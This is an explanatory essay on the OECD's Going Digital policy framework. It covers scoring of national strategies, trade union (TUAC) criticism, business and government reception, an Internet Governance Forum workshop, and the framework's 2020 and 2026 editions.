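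A high score does not show that a country's policies work. One awareness campaign can earn as many points as a large investment programme, and a promise counts even if no one has acted on it yet. Gierten and Lesher say that the indicator does not measure policy quality. They also note that a country that is catching up may write a broad strategy, while a more advanced one may now prefer several narrow plans. A simple comparison could then make broad strategies look harmful. The score also cannot show whether the OECD's Framework contains the right domains, because the benchmark is the Framework itself. Gierten and Lesher ask whether rarely covered domains, such as taxation, still belong in it.

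Frequent revision makes the effects even harder to measure. Fewer than one in five of the strategies scored in 2021 were still in place for the next scoring. The OECD sees this as a sign that governments are adapting to new technology. It also means that many strategies end before their effects on productivity, for example, can appear in the statistics.

### Digital government and AI since 2025

More recent evidence covers the use of technology inside government, a narrower field than national digital policy. The OECD's *Digital governments at a turning point* (2026) scores member countries separately on strategy, legal and policy tools, implementation and monitoring. In 2025 the average was 0.87 out of 1 for strategy, 0.78 for implementation and 0.65 for monitoring. The OECD concludes that the gap between design and delivery has not materially closed since 2023, although the difference between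 the average strategy and implementation scores fell from 0.18 to 0.09. Monitoring scores support its conclusion in some areas, including data policy, where the score stayed at about 0.45.

Although 89% of OECD member countries have ways to plan and estimate digital spending, only 25% carry out a cost-benefit analysis of projects afterwards. Australia tries to catch failures earlier by requiring major digital projects to pass reviews at several stages before they receive more money.

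Governments' use of AI has the same weakness. Nearly all member countries have a strategy for AI in government, 83% have at least one institution responsible for governing it, and 97% use AI in at least one area. But only 28% report having assessed the financial or other effects of any of these uses. To bring AI and digital policy closer together, the United Kingdom merged its Government Digital Service, its Central Digital and Data Office and its AI incubator in January 2025 into one body responsible for strategy, practical support and AI governance across departments.

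## How the report was received, used and revised

The most detailed criticism of *Going Digital* came from TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD. It published its assessment on 11 March 2019, the day the report came out. TUAC had sat on the report's steering group, so it knew the material well, but it also speaks for one side in disputes over work and pay.

### What the unions wanted

In TUAC's *Outcomes of the OECD’s Going Digital first phase* (2019), the unions describe the data as rich and praise the account of digital technologies, including AI. They also approve of much of the jobs chapter, including its attention to minimum wages and social dialogue, meaning talks between employers, unions and governments. They credit the OECD with showing how digital markets become concentrated and how some platforms profit from gaps in employment law. But they complain that the recommendations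 don't match this analysis and "fall short" of reining in disruptive business models and controlling how technology spreads.

The OECD and TUAC disagree partly about what the main problem is. The OECD thinks useful technology spreads too slowly, so it wants easier entry to markets, room for experiments and better-trained workers. TUAC fears that technology will spread in harmful ways before anyone has set rules for it. It wants governments to follow the precautionary principle, under which they may restrict something risky without waiting for full proof of harm. Under the OECD's approach, a warehouse that wanted to track how fast its staff move could test its tracking system in a regulatory sandbox, while the regulator watched the results. A precautionary regulator might first ask for evidence that the system was safe.

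TUAC also found the OECD too optimistic about "business dynamism", too ready to weaken employment protection, and uncritical of private equity and venture capital funds. It thought the OECD treated skills as the solution to almost every problem in the labour market. It criticised the advice on national strategies as top-down, with too few references to anyone outside government.

TUAC instead wanted a "just transition", with policies and money to keep workers in their jobs or move them to good new ones. It called for more collective bargaining, in which unions negotiate pay and conditions, and for unions to have a say in automation strategies, AI standards, infrastructure planning and training. It also wanted parliaments and local bodies to help shape digital strategies. TUAC would have liked a fuller discussion of industrial policy, climate change, the monitoring of workers and internet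 access in developing countries.

TUAC overstates the danger when it writes that half of all jobs will change significantly. The OECD's estimate is close to half only if it includes the jobs at high risk of automation.

The OECD addresses several of these demands in its summary of the 2019 advice in the *Digital Economy Outlook*. It asks governments to strengthen workers' voices and use dialogue with unions and employers to make jobs more stable, and says all workers should have the right to organise and bargain, whatever their contract. But it also recommends making it easier for firms to adjust their workforce. TUAC wanted much more emphasis on bargaining, which can give workers a binding agreement rather than just a hearing.

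The OECD editorial in the 2019 report acknowledges that median wages in most member countries had not kept up with productivity over two decades, and it proposes skills and social protection as remedies. Collective bargaining would act on wages more directly, though it might also make some employers slower to hire.

The OECD and TUAC are closer on social protection. The OECD wants benefits that workers can carry from job to job, and tax and benefit rules that give employers no reason to prefer one type of contract over another. TUAC (2019) asked for the same rights in all forms of work. They disagree more about money. TUAC stresses underfunded public services and tax avoidance, while the OECD worries that generous support could weaken the incentive to work. They also disagree more about job changes, with the OECD emphasising moves from declining to expanding jobs and TUAC putting more weight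 on keeping workers in the jobs they have.

TUAC's criticism is strongest on competition. The OECD advises authorities to monitor concentration, use flexible tools and co-operate across borders. TUAC also wanted governments to review whether competition law should aim to protect more than consumers' short-term interests. For example, a delivery platform can keep meals cheap while pushing down couriers' pay if the couriers have nowhere else to work. An authority that checks only consumer prices would miss this, even with better monitoring.

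The final report partly met the unions' objections to the project's interim report. TUAC (2018) had called it "highly debatable" to describe non-standard work as an important source of income and flexibility, but a year later it thought the OECD had handled the advantages and drawbacks of such work quite well. TUAC had also complained in 2018 that the OECD was ambiguous about disruptive business models, suggesting a mixture of self-regulation, voluntary standards and some revised rules. The final report did not satisfy it on that point.

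Other OECD work soon went further. The *Employment Outlook* of April 2019 called for "greater focus on collective bargaining and social dialogue", which TUAC welcomed in *OECD's Employment Outlook calls for a "Transition Agenda that Works for All"* (2019). TUAC also welcomed the AI Principles in May because they recognise that workers affected by AI need a fair transition.

The unions' demands have since become more specific. *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (Karamanli, 2026) presents a draft resolution that a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly adopted in September 2026. The resolution concerns the OECD's research on AI and work, not the Framework. The committee wants employers to assess AI systems together with workers before introducing them, and wants no one hired, promoted or dismissed by an automated system alone. A labour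 ministry could turn either proposal into law more easily than the Framework's advice to strengthen workers' voices.

### Business, ministers and other readers

Business was friendlier. Business at OECD, the employers' body, supports a whole-of-government approach that involves outside groups in its *Top 10 business priorities* (2019), and wants policy to build trust in business. Before the report was published, it had argued in *Expanding Digital Opportunities* (2019) against confining the effort to digital policy. Its members had also taken part in the project, as the US Council for International Business (USCIB) notes in *Wanner Shares Perspective on OECD Going Digital Summit*.

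At the launch, speakers for business, unions, civil society and internet engineers took part in a joint session. According to Digital Watch's *Going digital, stakeholder session* (2019), Russel Mills, secretary-general of Business at OECD, argued that restoring trust would be crucial. Unions and employers could both support "trust" as a heading, but the unions wanted stricter rules for companies.

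Governments gave the report general support. At the launch, Richard Raši, the Slovak deputy prime minister, called for more agile government, a start-up culture and the use of big data in official decisions, according to Digital Watch's *Strategies for digital transformation*. Digital change was the main theme when ministers from OECD member countries met in May 2019. IISD, a research institute for sustainable development, reported that the ministers asked the OECD to continue its integrated analysis of the digital transition and especially to develop better ways of measuring it.

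The ministers adopted the Recommendation on AI, but for the third year running they failed to produce a comprehensive statement (TUAC, 2019). The Slovak chair published the substantive conclusions separately. Since the two previous meetings had ended the same way, the cause was probably wider than digital policy. Still, governments found it easier to agree on AI principles than on a full programme for the digital economy.

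None of these readers was independent of the project, because the unions, business and governments had all helped to make the report. Signs of use are also weak evidence of quality. *OECD Going Digital Toolkit Notes*, on the European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, calls the Framework a "vital resource", but only while introducing the Toolkit. EconPapers, an index of economics publications, listed 14 citations of the OECD's 2020 Framework paper in March 2025, but an author may cite such a paper for a definition without testing its advice. The OECD's own Council similarly reused the report's distinction between digitisation, digitalisation and digital transformation in a later document.

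### The Internet Governance Forum workshop

On 29 November 2019, the US Council for International Business held a workshop on the Framework at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual United Nations meeting on internet policy. It organised the workshop with the Internet Society, which promotes an open internet, and the government of Colombia. In the Forum's *Integrated Policy Framework Key to Realize Digital Inclusion* (2019), the organisers asked whether the Framework offered an "implementable approach" to including everyone in the digital economy, and whether countries could readily use the Toolkit.

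Gierten, one of the report's drafters, presented the Framework as a response to ad hoc policymaking, according to Digital Watch's *Integrated policy framework key to realize digital inclusion* (2019). Alex Cooke, an Australian official, said his government had taken the Framework into account in its policy *Australia's Tech Future*. He thought the policy's four areas (people, services, digital assets and the enabling environment) fitted the Framework well. Australia evidently used the Framework as a guide rather than a template, so it is difficult to tell which measures the government would have left out without it.

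Jane Coffin of the Internet Society was more doubtful, especially about countries outside the OECD. She argued that ministries working in isolation may lose the connections between sectors that the Framework is supposed to create. This is a serious problem because the governments that most need better co-ordination are the least able to follow advice that depends on it. Coffin thought success would depend on winning local support, and described plans for "digital ambassadors" to train local governments.

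Ben Wallis of Microsoft said that countries without a digital ministry may have no natural body to bring other ministries together, so he saw a need for practical tools as well as principles. The Toolkit meets only part of that need, since its indicators can't settle disagreements between ministries, such as one between finance and telecoms over who should pay for rural cables.

Another participant pointed out that the people who write school curricula often hear little about digital change. Coffin replied that education ministries should work closely with communications ministries. The Framework is right in general to include skills, but someone still has to bring curriculum writers into the policy discussion.

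### The 2020 and 2026 editions

In March 2019 the OECD cited the full Framework paper as "forthcoming". It published the paper on 14 February 2020 as No. 292 in its Digital Economy Papers series, eleven months after the report that relied on it. The new edition, No. 381, is dated 2 March 2026. The table compares the names of the dimensions.

| Dimension | Chapter title in the 2019 report | Name in both the 2020 and 2026 editions |
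|---|---|---|
| Access | Enhancing access | Access to communications infrastructures, services and data |
| Use | Increasing effective use | Effective use of digital technologies and data |
| Innovation | Unleashing innovation | Digital and data-driven innovation |
| Jobs | Ensuring good jobs for all | Good jobs for all |
| Society | Promoting social prosperity | Social prosperity and inclusion |
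| Trust | Strengthening trust | Trust in the digital age |
| Market openness | Fostering market openness | Market openness in digital business environments |

In 2020 the OECD added the word "data" to the names of three of the framework's policy dimensions, making explicit what the 2019 chapters already covered. The names then stayed the same for six years. The OECD gives the same four examples of cross-cutting issues in its 2020 and 2026 abstracts. In 2026 it offers guidance on a "whole-of-economy and society approach", nearly the same phrase it used in the foreword of the 2019 report.

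The COVID-19 pandemic came between the two editions. In the *Digital Economy Outlook 2020*, the OECD argued that the crisis strengthened the case for co-ordination and might have changed the trade-offs between policies. It advised governments to re-evaluate their digital policies, using the same steps as in 2019. Its chapter on the Framework did not work through an example of a changed trade-off, although the pandemic offered several. For instance, a health ministry that wanted phone data to trace infections had a stronger case against the privacy regulator than a year earlier. The chapter's comments on AI are also brief. The OECD expected AI to raise productivity in services such as personal transport and accommodation, and repeated its concerns about bias and accountability.

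According to НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, the 2026 edition draws on newer evidence of how digital technology affects different policy areas. The OECD updated the framework because digital change had accelerated since it prepared the first version in 2017–2018. The OECD's abstract doesn't mention AI or online safety. The paper may still discuss AI, but the abstract shows that AI has not become a dimension or one of the listed transversal issues.

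The OECD has developed its detailed work on AI elsewhere. TUAC's *Technology and digital policy* reports that in September 2018 the OECD was already planning an AI observatory as part of the project's second phase. The OECD's *About the Toolkit* lists AI as one of six technologies that underpin digital transformation and refers readers to that observatory, OECD.AI, for more detail. Since 2019, the list has gained quantum computing and no longer has separate entries for big data and computing power.

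Online safety has become a separate theme in the Toolkit. The 2019 report covered parts of it under society, where the OECD reported that about 9% of 15-year-olds said they had experienced cyberbullying and 54% felt "really bad" without an internet connection. The OECD found no clear link between digital technology and health, and recommended further monitoring. Its *Online safety* page now covers child protection, support for older users, mental health, and illegal or misleading content. These subjects belong partly to society and partly to trust, so a theme that cuts across the dimensions suits them.

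### Why the seven dimensions lasted

The OECD has kept the seven dimensions through a pandemic and the arrival of generative AI, and it writes in the 2026 abstract that they have "stood the test of time". They were not hard to keep, because it is difficult to think of a digital technology that would fall outside all seven. In a discussion of AI at the 2019 workshop, Gierten himself said that any technology could be relevant to any of the dimensions.

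New technologies such as generative AI fit easily into the framework. The supply of computing power falls under access, copyright in training data under innovation, the effect on programmers under jobs, convincing fakes under trust, and dependence on a few foreign suppliers under market openness. But a minister could classify all these problems correctly and still not know whether to make developers pay for the books they use as training data.

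More specific advice goes out of date faster. The OECD amended its Recommendation on AI in 2024, five years after adopting it. That doesn't make the Recommendation worse than the Framework, because guidance on what AI developers and governments should do is more likely to need amending than a heading as broad as "trust".

The Framework's broad categories have outlasted particular technologies, as the OECD intended, and their stability allows the OECD to compare countries' strategies over several years. But the categories also favour some policy concerns over others, since market openness has its own dimension while collective bargaining is a small part of jobs. TUAC's objections in 2019 were largely about such choices of emphasis, and keeping the same seven headings does not resolve them.

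A better test is whether governments now work together more effectively. In June 2026 the OECD warned that member countries could miss their goals for modernising public services. Global Government Forum's *OECD warns ‘institutional incoherence’ is undermining members’ digital ambitions* (2026) reports that the "common thread" was a lack of connection between initiatives and policies. The warning concerns digital government, only part of the Framework's subject, but it suggests that the OECD identified a lasting problem in 2019 and that its advice has not been enough to solve it.
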